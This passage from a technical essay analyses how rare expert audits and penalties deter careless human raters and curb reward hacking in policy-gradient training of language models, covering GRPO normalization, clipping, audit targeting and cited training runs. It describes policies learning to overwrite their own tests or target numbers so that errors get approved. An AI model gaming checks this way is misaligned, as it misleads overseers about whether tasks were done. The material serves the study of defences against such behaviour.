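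With a fixed penalty, the expert work needed for deterrence grows in proportion to the number of raters. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) proposes a hierarchy to avoid this. For each rater at the top level, an expert grades one item that the rater also grades. Each of those raters shares one item with each of several raters below, and so on down the hierarchy. With three levels of raters and ten raters under each checker, ten expert checks are enough for 1,110 raters.

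In the model, a large enough penalty makes careful work the best choice at every level. Raters at the top work carefully because the expert may check them, so they can reliably check the next level. Raters need to know their level but not who checks them. If they don't know their level, giving the same answer to everything can also be an equilibrium, since most would expect to be checked by another rater who does the same. The scheme needs enough competent raters, and it can spread shared mistakes. If a persuasive wrong answer fools the raters at the top, those below them may lose money for spotting the error.

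### How people respond to rare penalties

Becker's model implies that a risk-neutral person responds equally to a 10% increase in the chance of punishment and a 10% increase in its severity. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggesting that the chance usually matters more, and he infers that offenders like taking risks, at least over the range of punishments in the data.

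Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed a much larger body of research and reached a similar conclusion about behavior. The evidence for deterrence is more consistent for certainty than for severity, and the chance of getting caught matters most. Lengthening already long prison sentences adds little. Losing a bonus is very different from going to prison, but this evidence gives reason to doubt that a 25-dollar penalty at a 2% audit rate deters carelessness as well as a 5-dollar penalty at a 10% rate.

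People may also respond weakly to rare penalties because they learn about them from experience. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss resembles the effort of careful work, and the gamble resembles skimming when audits are uncommon. Among people who read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn the odds by sampling each option.

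Small samples explain part of the difference. Someone who tries the gamble 15 times sees the large loss 1.5 times on average, but has a 55% chance of seeing it once or not at all. Similarly, at a 2% audit rate, 36% of raters who skim 50 answers have none of them audited, compared with 0.5% at a 10% rate.

*Continuous Punishment and the Potential of Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) favors mild penalties for every visible violation. Its evidence comes from laboratory studies, an attempt to reduce cheating in exams, and simulations of people who learn from experience. For a developer, however, frequent expert audits are expensive. It may help to announce the audit rate and tell raters the result of every audit, so that they don't have to learn the risk only from their own penalties. This applies only to human raters, since an announcement has no effect on a model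 in training.

In a field experiment with the Danish tax authority, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*) selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly assigned half of them to a thorough audit. The following year, the researchers sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves, warning that an audit was either certain or 50% likely. Past audits and warning letters both increased the income that people reported themselves, but neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority.

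Evasion was close to zero for income that someone else had reported and substantial for self-reported income. Someone else reports most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. This suggests that routine comparison with an independent record can prevent more evasion than rare audits. A developer has no equally reliable record of what a rater should have said, although overlapping ratings provide a weak substitute. The letters also threatened a far higher chance of audit than a 2% scheme would, so their effect doesn't show that very rare audits work.

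Other evidence seems more favorable to rare enforcement. Many firms in the United States appeared to follow pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines rare and small. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988. In his model, as Garvie and Keeler (1994) summarize it, a first offense carries no fine, but it moves the firm into a group that faces more frequent monitoring and the maximum fine.

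A developer could treat raters the same way. Suppose it uses perfect audits to check 1% of ratings from raters in good standing, and moves a rater who fails to a watched group without charging a fine. In the watched group, it audits 6% of ratings and fines the rater $5 for each failure. One in six passed audits returns the rater to good standing.

A rater who always skims eventually stays in the watched group and loses an average of 30 cents per rating. A rater who skims while in good standing but reads while watched spends half the time in each group, at an average cost of 25 cents per rating. This is the cheapest plan, since always reading costs 50 cents. The scheme therefore gets careful work half the time with an overall audit rate of 3.5%. With a uniform 3.5% audit rate and the same 5-dollar penalty, a rater who minimizes cost would never read carefully.

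The example also shows a limit of this approach. The rater still skims while in good standing, because being moved to the watched group only means having to do the careful work the rater was avoiding. Garvie and Keeler also cite later work in which a regulator that also wanted to keep the cost of controlling pollution low was likely to do best with maximum fines at all times. Firms may also obey pollution rules for reasons other than inspections, such as their reputation.

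Gao and colleagues penalize workers who fail an audit by requiring them to complete unpaid training tasks before returning to paid work. If a failed audit costs a rater $5 in pay plus 15 unpaid tasks that each take 50 cents' worth of effort, the total penalty is $12.50, and a 4% audit rate deters carelessness as well as a 10% rate would with the lost pay alone. Even a worker who rushes through the tasks loses some time.

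An experiment tested the idea on 41 people, most of them engineering graduate students. Participants added pairs of two-digit numbers and earned points for each accepted answer. They had three minutes for each of three sets and could attempt as many sums as they liked. In the first set, the software checked every answer. In the second, it checked 30% and accepted the rest automatically. In the third, it again checked 30%, but participants were given 15 training tasks when a check found an error.

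Most participants were very accurate when the software checked everything and very inaccurate when it checked only 30% without training. With 30% checked, a random answer earned 70% of the points on average, so guessing earned more points per minute if it took less than 70% of the time needed for a correct sum. Five of the 41 still worked accurately, and the exit survey suggested that their work ethic kept them from exploiting the rule.

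Adding the training tasks brought accuracy back to about the level of the fully checked set. The median improvement over the second set was significantly greater than 60 percentage points. The effect is large, but participants earned virtual points instead of wages and were told to earn as many as possible. Gao and colleagues do not report varying the order of the sets, so practice may have helped in the third. With a 30% audit rate, participants also experienced the penalty often. At 2%, a wrong answer would have led to training once in fifty times instead of about once in three, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have responded to that.

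## Adding audit penalties to policy-gradient training

Announcing a penalty can make raters more careful, but it doesn't change a policy-gradient update, which depends only on the rewards in the current batch. An audit penalty therefore affects the policy only after an audit catches an error and lowers the reward.

The argument Moya and colleagues use for hidden facts about correctness also applies to a penalty that nobody has yet imposed. Given the same random choices, a training run with an audit penalty of a million stays identical to one without audits until an audit first catches an error. If the policy produces one accepted error per batch and the audit rate is 1%, the first catch takes 100 batches on average, and there is a 37% chance that 100 batches pass without one. Each batch before the first catch may reinforce the error.

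The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward shapes a network mechanically, and that a trained agent will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. A contributor to the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this fails even for policy gradients because of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns. A language model that reads about audits in its prompt might also write more careful answers. But both effects depend on what earlier training has built into the model, and the update rule guarantees neither.

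### Weighting the penalty by the chance of an audit

If audits are rare, each catch has to count for the errors that the audits missed. Let $a$ be the reward for an approved output and $c$ the reward that an accepted error would get if experts checked everything. With audit rate $p$, the reward $R$ for a caught error should satisfy

$$pR+(1-p)a=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=a+\frac{c-a}{p}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting applied to the correction $c-a$. An output that passes its audit keeps the reward $a$ because it needs no correction. Accepted errors now receive the right reward on average, although no single error receives exactly that reward.

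The actual reward is either $a$ or $R$, and these differ by $(a-c)/p$. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is $p(1-p)$ times the square of their difference, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\frac{(c-a)^2(1-p)}{p}.$$

The table shows what this means when approval earns 1, an accepted error should earn 0, and a batch contains 64 accepted errors.

| Audit rate | Reward for a caught error | Standard deviation of an error's reward | Chance that audits catch none of the 64 |
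|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 1.0 | practically 0 |
| 10% | −9 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 2% | −49 | 7.0 | 27% |
| 1% | −99 | 9.9 | 53% |
| 0.1% | −999 | 31.6 | 94% |

At a 1% audit rate, every accepted error gets a reward of 1 in more than half of the batches, as if there were no audits. If audits catch one error, the 64 rewards average −0.56, and if they catch two, the average is −2.1. No batch averages the intended 0. The standard deviation of the batch average is 1.24, which is larger than the reduction from 1 to 0 that the audits are meant to produce.

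More data reduces this noise, but the number of catches matters more than the number of outputs. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to 0.1 takes 9,900 accepted errors at a 1% audit rate (99 catches) and 900 at a 10% rate (90 catches). If 15% of approved outputs are errors, 99 catches take about 660 audits.

Moya and colleagues apply the same weighting to the gradient. They warn that when audits are rare, a single correction may not oppose the errors, even if corrections do so on average. Errors that have no chance of being audited keep their full reward.

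Expert mistakes also add noise. If experts catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject 3% of good outputs, as in the earlier example, the weighted reward averages 0.10 for an accepted error and 0.97 for a good output, the same as if these experts had judged every output. Good outputs still receive a higher average reward than errors, but when errors are rare, most of the rewards of −99 can go to good outputs unless a second expert reviews the rejections.

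### When an error scores worse than a failure

A developer may prefer a fixed penalty. If a caught error receives $P$ and an honest failure receives $b$, an accepted error scores below a failure on average when

$$pP+(1-p)a<b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P<a+\frac{b-a}{p}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a 10% audit rate, $P$ has to be below −9, the value at which an error and a failure have the same expected reward. This threshold is Becker's condition for a risk-neutral person, with a gain of $a-b$ from the error and a loss of $a-P$ if it is caught.

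The threshold of −9 assumes that failing is the only alternative. A person can compare an offense with options that they have only thought about, whereas a policy-gradient update compares an output with others that the policy has actually sampled. When the baseline is the group's average, an output has a positive advantage if it scores above the average of the other outputs in its group. Suppose a share $g$ of those outputs are correct and the rest are honest failures. Their average reward is $g$, so an accepted error has a negative advantage on average when

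$$P<1-\frac{1-g}{p}.$$

At a 10% audit rate, this threshold is −9 if none of the alternatives are correct, −4 if half are, and 0 if 90% are. Giving a caught error a score of 0 may therefore be almost enough on easy prompts, but on hard prompts, where the policy rarely finds a correct answer, it leaves the error scoring well above everything else in the group.

No penalty can steer the policy toward correct outputs on a prompt where it samples only accepted errors. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are errors, and an audit catches one. The caught error receives −9 and the other seven receive 1, so the group's average is −0.25. The caught error has an advantage of −8.75, and each of the others has +1.25. Since each error is equally likely to be caught, its average advantage is zero. Individual updates shift probability from one error to another, but the group contains no correct output to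 reinforce.

Even a large penalty can't teach the policy to solve a task if it never samples a solution. If a group of samples contains only errors and honest failures, penalizing the errors makes honest failures more likely. That may be an improvement, since an honest failure is easier to notice.

### When training only subtracts the group's average

The choice between more audits and larger penalties is simplest when training subtracts the group's average and does nothing else to the rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the expected gradient then depends only on each error's chance of an audit multiplied by its correction. For accepted error $i$ with audit probability $\pi_i$ and caught reward $c_i$, that product is

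$$\pi_i(c_i-a).$$

The proof uses only linearity, which preserves averages at each step. The product is the average change in the error's reward, the group's average is a sum of rewards divided by a constant, and the gradient is a weighted sum of advantages.

Of the four sorting programs in the opening example, A sorts correctly, B returns stored results, and C and D fail. B gets a reward of 1 when it isn't audited. Auditing B every time and giving it 0 lowers its average reward by 1. Auditing it 10% of the time and giving it −9 has the same average effect, because each audit lowers its reward by 10.

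| Program | Advantage without an audit | Always audited, B gets 0 | 10% audit rate, B caught and gets −9 | Average at the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +0.75 | +3.00 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.50 | −0.25 | −7.00 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.25 | +2.00 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.25 | +2.00 | −0.25 |

The averages agree for all four programs, but the individual updates are very different. When an audit catches B, the update strongly reinforces the two failing programs because the penalty lowers the group's average reward to −2.

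Auditing whole groups instead of picking outputs one at a time also leaves the expected gradient unchanged and affects only the noise, as long as each output has the same chance of an audit and the same correction. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which studies prompts with random outcomes, supports the same conclusion. It finds that without division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage in a group of $G$ outputs is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one, or 7/8 of it in a group of eight. This factor appears because each output contributes to its own baseline, and it doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient.

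In this simple case, a larger penalty can offset a smaller chance of an audit in the expected gradient, just as it would for a risk-neutral person. Standard GRPO adds a step that breaks this equivalence.

### How dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty

A huge penalty increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which partly cancels the penalty. For the sorting programs, using the sample standard deviation as Li and colleagues do, B's advantage is −1.49 instead of −7 when an audit catches it, and +0.87 when it isn't caught. At a 10% audit rate, B's average advantage is +0.63, so training reinforces B, although a full audit would give it −0.50.

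No penalty can push an output's advantage below a fixed limit. Suppose one output in a group of $K$ receives a very large negative reward $R$ and the others receive small rewards. The group's average is about $R/K$, so the output's deviation from it is about $(K-1)R/K$. The standard deviation is about $|R|/\sqrt K$. Dividing gives

$$A_{\text{caught}}\to-\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K},\qquad A_{\text{others}}\to+\frac1{\sqrt K}.$$

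In a group of eight, the limits on the advantages are −2.47 for the caught output and +0.35 for each of the others. Li and colleagues call this *saturation*. Every other output, including accepted errors that escaped the audit, ends up with nearly the same positive advantage.

Their worked example shows how much is lost. A group has four accepted errors with a reward of 1.2 and four honest failures with a reward of 0.2. The intended reward for an error is −0.8 and the audit rate is 28%, so the weighted reward for a caught error is

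$$1.2+\frac{-0.8-1.2}{0.28}\approx-5.94.$$

If an audit catches one of the four errors, that error's advantage is −2.42. The three uncaught errors get +0.59 each, and each failure gets +0.17. Changing the caught error's reward from −5.94 to −99 would lower its advantage only to −2.47.

To measure the total effect, Li and colleagues add up the advantages of all the errors and divide by the size of the group. They call the result the *hack mass*, and it is positive when the advantages favor the errors overall. The table gives the hack mass for each number of catches.

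| Errors caught | Chance | Hack mass with division by the standard deviation | Hack mass without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.468 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.083 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.536 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.250 |

A full audit that gave every error −0.8 would produce −0.468 with the division and −0.250 without it. Without the division, weighting also averages −0.250, as intended. With the division, it averages +0.016, much better than the +0.468 of an unaudited group but still slightly in favor of the errors. Weighting relies on severe corrections in the groups where audits catch errors to make up for the groups where they catch nothing, and the division shrinks those corrections.

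Lower audit rates make this worse. For this group, Li and colleagues' general bound implies that at a 1% audit rate, no penalty for caught errors, however large, can bring the average hack mass below +0.43. Below an audit rate of about 16%, no penalty can make it negative. In a group of two, with one error and one failure, that threshold rises to 50%. Harsher penalties therefore cannot make up for rare audits here the way they do in Becker's model.

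Saturation can still help a developer if audits are frequent enough to catch at least one error in nearly every group. Li and colleagues calculate a case with eight errors, two correct outputs and six failures. If each approved output has a 40% chance of an audit, the chance of catching at least one error is 98%. With a caught reward of −11.5, auditing outputs separately brings the average hack mass to −0.149. Auditing the whole group 40% of the time leaves it at +0.033, because nothing changes the other 60% of the time. With a milder caught reward of 0, whole-group audits do slightly better, at +0.116 compared with +0.132 for separate audits.

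Leaving out the division is one remedy, but it also changes which prompts training emphasizes. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups weights an improvement in a prompt's success rate $s$ by $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. An extra percentage point therefore counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, counts every percentage point equally. "Success" here means approval by the cheap feedback, so neither weighting distinguishes correct outputs from errors that the feedback approved.

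Another option is to calculate the standard deviation over the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025) does this, and proves that the per-group version gives biased advantages. A caught error's advantage can then fall further, to about −16 in a batch of 256. But if one caught error gets a reward of −99 and the other rewards are evenly split between 0 and 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 6.2. This shrinks the gap between the advantages of a pass and a failure from 2 to 0.16 for every prompt in the batch, so the model learns very little from ordinary rewards in that update.

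A slowly changing scale avoids both problems but allows the large update again. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) normalize a network's training targets with running estimates of their mean and spread. If each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in those estimates, a normalized target can range from -100 to 100. They warn that when the scale adapts too slowly, the first unusually large target can cause an update large enough to harm learning.

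### Reflecting the reward of a caught error

The size of a penalty matters less when an audit covers a whole group. Suppose every approved output in a group is an error and all the others are honest failures with reward $b$. If the auditor also gives each error the reward $b$, as an expert verdict of "wrong" would normally imply, every output has the same reward and every advantage is zero. The audit then stops training from reinforcing the errors but doesn't make them less likely.

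Li and colleagues therefore propose the *reflected* reward

$$c=2b-a.$$

The reward for a caught error is as far below $b$, the reward for failure, as $a$, the reward for approval, is above it. If approval earns 1 and failure earns 0, a caught error gets −1. In the eight-output example, the errors move from 1.2 to −0.8 while the failures stay at 0.2. Each output's distance from the group's average keeps its size but changes sign, and the standard deviation stays the same. Each error's advantage therefore goes from +0.94 to −0.94, and each failure's from −0.94 to +0.94.

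For other penalties, the result depends on how training calculates advantages. If it only subtracts the average, the push against the errors is proportional to $(b-c)/(a-b)$, so a caught reward halfway between $b$ and the reflected reward gives half the push. If training also divides by the standard deviation, any caught reward below $b$ reverses the push completely, apart from the effect of a small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A caught reward between $a$ and $b$ leaves the errors with positive advantages under both methods. So if a detector only discounts the reward for suspicious outputs, training may still reinforce them, more weakly if it only subtracts the average and about as strongly as before if it also divides by the standard deviation.

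The reversal is exact only in groups without correct outputs. In the sorting example, B's centered advantage goes from +0.50 to −1.00 when its reward becomes −1, because A keeps its reward of 1. An exact reversal requires the reward $2\mu-a$, where $\mu$ is the average reward of the outputs that are not accepted errors. Here $\mu$ is 1/3, so B would get −1/3 and an advantage of −0.50. The other three advantages would each rise by 1/3, which preserves the differences between them. However, the auditor has to check every approved output in the group to find $\mu$.

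Li and colleagues prefer the simpler fixed reward partly because a caught error then ranks last in its group. In their two tasks, malformed outputs receive a reward of 0, while the reflected rewards are −0.8 in one task and −2.5 in the other. A caught error can therefore never have a positive advantage, even if every other output in its group is malformed.

Reflection doesn't make up for unaudited groups. If auditors check the eight-output group 28% of the time, the average hack mass is $0.72\times0.468-0.28\times0.468$, or +0.206. If they choose groups at random, they would need to audit more than half to make this average negative. A developer who audits fewer has to give the corrections more weight or direct the audits to the groups where they matter most.

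### Correcting advantages instead of rewards

When a developer weights rewards under GRPO, they multiply the correction by $1/p$ before dividing by the standard deviation, and the division undoes much of the weighting. With a group-level correction, the developer instead calculates normalized advantages first and then weights the change in them. Li and colleagues credit this method to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who proposed it for auditing coding agents.

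An auditor checks a whole group with probability $q$. Let $A_i^{w}$ be output $i$'s advantage under the cheap rewards and $A_i^{F}$ its advantage after a full audit. With $Z=1$ if the group gets an audit and $Z=0$ otherwise, training uses

$$\hat A_i=A_i^{w}+\frac{Z}{q}\big(A_i^{F}-A_i^{w}\big).$$

Since $Z/q$ averages 1, $\hat A_i$ averages $A_i^{F}$. This holds with or without the division by the standard deviation, because both sets of advantages are fully computed before the weighting. If the training software normalizes the advantages again after the weighting, the bias returns.

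In the eight-output example, an error's advantage is +0.94 without an audit and −0.94 with one, a change of −1.87. At $q=0.28$, the correction multiplies this change by about 3.6, so errors in an audited group get an advantage of −5.75. This is far beyond the limit of −2.47 for normalized rewards, but the average over audited and unaudited groups is −0.94, as intended.

| Scheme for the eight-output group | Average number of outputs audited | Average hack mass |
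|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | +0.468 |
| Whole group audited 28% of the time, reflected reward | 1.12 | +0.206 |
| Single outputs audited at 28%, weighted reward | 1.12 | +0.016 |
| Whole group audited 28% of the time, group-level correction | 1.12 | −0.468 |
| Full audit, reflected reward | 4 | −0.468 |

The correct average again comes with noise. The variance of a corrected advantage is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_i)=\frac{1-q}{q}\big(A_i^{F}-A_i^{w}\big)^2.$$

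For each error in the example, the push has a standard deviation of 3.0, more than three times its intended average. At an audit rate of 1%, an audited error's advantage would be −186, which is as extreme as the weighted rewards were. The correction removes the bias that normalization causes, but audits still catch few errors. The resulting noise appears to have separately harmed Li and colleagues' training runs.

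Moya and colleagues add a separate term to the gradient, leaving the rewards and advantages unchanged. They estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction that increases the total probability of accepted errors, from the audited errors, weighting each by the inverse of its audit probability. Subtracting $\lambda\nabla p_H$ from the reward gradient has the same expected effect as lowering the average reward of errors by $\lambda$. Their version, *projected audit correction*, first removes the component of that direction along the reward gradient $g_R$. To a first approximation, the correction then does not change how fast total acceptance grows, so any probability the errors lose goes to correct outputs.

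This works only if the correction outweighs the pressure toward errors that the cheap reward creates. Writing $P_\perp$ for the projection, the probability of accepted errors falls when

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2>\nabla p_H^{\top}g_R.$$

Suppose the paper's simple policy has one correct output with a probability of 20%, one accepted error with 30% and one rejected output with 50%. The condition then requires $\lambda$ above about 2.2. Without the projection, 0.9 would be enough, because the correction could also lower the error's probability by reducing total acceptance. The guarantee assumes that audits cover all the errors the policy produces, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors point in a similar direction to the rest.

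### Clipping and the optimizer

All the averages so far describe the gradient before the training software limits or rescales it. These limits are meant to keep rare, extreme values from destabilizing training, but they also weaken audit penalties, which are rare and extreme by design.

*Reward clipping* replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest end of the range. As van Hasselt and colleagues explain, an early system for Atari games clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one algorithm could handle games with very different scores. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man could be worth 1,600 points, but the system counted it as 1. Clipping thus trained the system to maximize how often it got rewards instead of their sum, which sometimes changed its behavior.

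Audit penalties work by lowering the average reward for accepted errors, so clipping them weakens the correction. If clipping turns −99 into −1, an accepted error at a 1% audit rate has an average reward of $0.99-0.01$, or 0.98, instead of the intended 0. The audits then deliver only 2% of the intended correction. With a 10% audit rate and a penalty of −9, also clipped to −1, the average is 0.80. A developer who clips rewards has to apply the audit correction after clipping or allow a much wider range.

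Clipping helps when extreme values mostly disrupt training. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) studies control tasks with a penalty for speed. Capping the penalty reduced the influence of rare high-speed samples on the network that predicts future reward, and restored much of the performance where the uncapped reward had failed. A developer who removes a cap so that audit penalties apply in full may therefore bring back the instability it prevented.

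GRPO also takes from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an earlier training method, a limit on how far a batch can change the probability of an output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limit using the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. In a language model, an action is usually a single token. A negative advantage stops lowering the token's probability once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often between 0.1 and 0.3. With $\epsilon=0.2$, this happens after the probability has fallen by about 20%, whether the advantage was −2 or −200. If the probability has risen since sampling, the negative advantage still lowers it.

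This limit matters only when training makes more than one update from the same batch, because the ratio is 1 at the first update. Li and colleagues make one update per batch in one of their tasks and two in the other, so the limit has few chances to apply. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that repeated updates can still carry the policy past the limit, because the optimizer keeps some momentum from earlier steps.

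If the whole batch's gradient is longer than a set maximum at any update, *gradient clipping* shrinks it to that length without changing its direction. Li and colleagues use a maximum of 1 in both tasks.

Gradient clipping weakens rare audit penalties. Suppose each update contains one accepted error whose gradient has length 1 before it is multiplied by its reward, and ignore the baseline and all other outputs. At a 1% audit rate, 100 updates contain on average 99 contributions of +1, which reinforce the error, and one of −99, which discourages it. These cancel, as they should for an intended reward of 0. If clipping limits the gradient's length to 1, the −99 shrinks to −1 and the total becomes +98, so nearly all of the reinforcement remains. In a real batch, clipping also shrinks the contributions of correct outputs that share an update with a caught error.

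The optimizer also limits how much a rare penalty can change the model. Both of Li and colleagues' tasks use AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Fontana and colleagues find that this makes training largely insensitive to the overall scale of rewards, so doubling every reward, penalties included, changes little. A rare penalty produces a larger gradient than usual, but that gradient also enlarges the estimate Adam divides by. With a typical setting, in which each new squared gradient has a weight of 1 in 1,000, a single enormous gradient can move a parameter by only about 32 times the learning rate in total. With a weight of 1 in 100, it can move the parameter by about 10 times the learning rate. The ordinary updates that follow are smaller than usual until the estimate falls back.

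Larger batches can reduce these distortions by including some catches in every update. With 6,400 accepted errors per update instead of 64, a 1% audit rate catches about 64 of them. The standard deviation of the average reward across all accepted errors falls from 1.24 to 0.12, so the gradient is about the same size across updates and clipping no longer shrinks the corrective updates more than the others. But each update then needs a hundred times as many outputs and audits. Auditing 10% of the original batch takes only ten times as many audits. It catches about six errors per update, needs a reward of only −9 for each caught error, and gives a standard deviation of 0.38.

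## Training runs with only some outputs audited

Several teams have trained language models with audits that cover only some outputs or with checks that miss some errors. Li and colleagues did the largest set of runs, using the two tasks with loopholes described at the start. In LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, a program can replace its own test, and in Countdown-Code it can overwrite its target number. Moya and colleagues tried their correction on a smaller model and a simpler task.

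Both teams started from policies that already made many accepted errors. They repeated their main comparisons with different random choices, and each repetition is a *seed*.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code | Digit replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Moya and colleagues |
| Model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2, 0.5 billion |
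| Parameters that training changes | A small added set | All | A small added set |
| Outputs per step | 256 | 256 | 16 |
| Steps | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Accepted errors at the start | 24% | 25% | 39% |
| Main audit rates, as a share of approved outputs | 33% | 28% | 25%, 50% and 100% |
| Reward for approval, failure and caught error | 3.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 | Separate correction to the update |
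| Seeds in the main comparison | 3 | 3 | 5 |

### Starting with the groups that have the fewest approvals

Li and colleagues sort groups of outputs by how many the cheap feedback approved, then audit whole groups, fewest approvals first, until the budget runs out. Suppose four groups have 2, 3, 5 and 10 approvals, and the budget is 33% of approved outputs, or 6.6 audits on average. The auditor checks all 5 approvals in the first two groups, then checks the whole third group with a probability of 32%, which brings the average to 6.6. The auditor doesn't check the group with 10 approvals.

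The order matters because an approved error gets a larger advantage when fewer other outputs in its group are approved. In a group of 16, GRPO gives an error an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only approved output, 1.68 if it is one of four, and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. When every approved output in a group is an error, the reflected reward from the previous section reverses these advantages. Using 12 audits on three groups with four approved errors each therefore removes three times as much reinforcement as using them on one group with twelve.

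Li and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible under certain conditions. Let $\mu_k^0$ be the expected hack mass of a group with $k$ approvals when nobody audits it, and $\mu_k^1$ the same quantity after a full audit. The value of each audit in that group is then

$$d_k=\frac{\mu_k^0-\mu_k^1}{k}.$$

If $d_k$ is never negative and never rises with $k$, auditing the groups with the fewest approvals first gives the lowest expected hack mass for a given average number of audits. The proof treats spending the audit budget as a knapsack problem, solved by choosing the most valuable audits first. It shows that this order is best only among schemes that audit whole groups, choose them by their number of approvals alone, and give every caught error the same reward. It also assumes that the mix of errors and correct outputs in a group depends only on its number of approvals.

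The condition on $d_k$ can fail if errors are concentrated in groups with many approvals. In a simple model, a group's approvals are all errors with probability $\rho_k$ and all correct otherwise, which gives

$$d_k=\frac{2\rho_k}{K}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In groups of 16 outputs, the auditor should check the approvals in a group with twelve before those in a group with four only if each of the twelve is more than three times as likely to be an error. Li and colleagues tested the rule on 72 collections of outputs from saved policies, scoring each collection in two ways. The rule was the best scheme of its kind in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

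### Results with a third of approved outputs audited

The theorem covers a single update to a fixed policy, not a whole training run. On LeetCode, Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing audits, all with the same budget rule and −2.5 reward for a caught error.

| Audits in LeetCode | Accepted errors in the last ten steps, by seed | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% (one seed) | 0 |
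| Whole groups, fewest approvals first | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.2% | 1,353 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36%, 52%, 45% | 2,575 |
| Single outputs at random | 46%, 50%, 56% | about 2,650 |

When the groups with the fewest approvals came first, accepted errors almost disappeared within about ten steps. The resulting policies also made almost none on problems outside the training set, while policies trained with randomly ordered groups made them in 49% to 62% of outputs. Both schemes produced about the same share of correct outputs, so they differed mainly in how many of the remaining outputs were accepted errors rather than honest failures.

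Targeted audits were also more likely to find errors. In the first five steps, before the policies had moved far apart, 55% to 63% of targeted audits caught an error, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups. The number of audits was set as a share of approved outputs, so it fell further as errors stopped getting approval.

In Countdown-Code, accepted errors made up 0.1% of the last outputs with targeted audits and 50% with randomly ordered groups. The random scheme used 69% more audits, and its policy's test accuracy was 5.3 percentage points lower. This comparison used one seed.

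Targeted audits worked only when the reward for caught errors was low enough. In single LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step and gave caught errors a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest failure. The error rate ended at 46% when they audited the groups with the fewest approvals and at 42% when they chose groups at random. When they audited the groups with the fewest approvals but gave caught errors −2.5, the error rate ended at 0.04%. As the previous section explained, a verdict of "wrong" that only cancels the reward removes the push toward errors in the audited groups but doesn't oppose it in the others.

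Auditing every approved output did not always eliminate accepted errors. With a reward of 0.5 for errors, the policy ended with 21%, 1% and 8% accepted errors in three seeds. With a reward of −2.5, all three seeds ended with none. Errors may have persisted at the higher reward partly because a LeetCode program can both solve the problem and define its own test. The full test suite marks such a program correct, so the policy is still rewarded for defining its own test, which reinforces a habit that produces errors on harder problems.

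The habit of defining its own test could be common even where the policy's errors were rare. After training with randomly ordered groups, the policy defined its own test in 99% of outputs on the easiest third of a set of problems and made accepted errors in 2%. On the hardest third, it defined its own test in 94% of outputs and made accepted errors in 32%. An auditor who counted only errors on the easy problems would have missed the habit.

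### What happened with smaller budgets

In both LeetCode seeds that Li and colleagues ran, auditing the groups with the fewest approvals first still worked with a 20% audit budget, leaving 0.1% and 0.3% accepted errors. With a 10% budget it failed in both seeds, leaving 40% and 45%, because the corrections in the few audited groups could no longer outweigh the reinforcement in the rest.

The smaller budget also saved few audits. One of the 10% runs used 801, while the 20% runs used about 840. Errors kept getting approved in that 10% run, so the number of approved outputs stayed high and the auditor had to keep checking a share of them.

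A heavier penalty helped only temporarily. With a 10% budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught errors, accepted errors fell to 2% by about step 20, then rose to 10% in the last five steps. The scheme would have looked successful if the run had ended at step 20. When the researchers continued the run with the optimizer's memory cleared, errors reached 45% within ten steps.

Two other approaches did work at 10%, with one seed each. The first multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division by the standard deviation, and ended with 0.04% errors after 456 audits. The second was the group-level correction from the previous section, which ended with 0.8% errors after 540 audits. Both approaches strengthened the penalty after the division, which would otherwise have shrunk it.

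### Penalties that would deter a person

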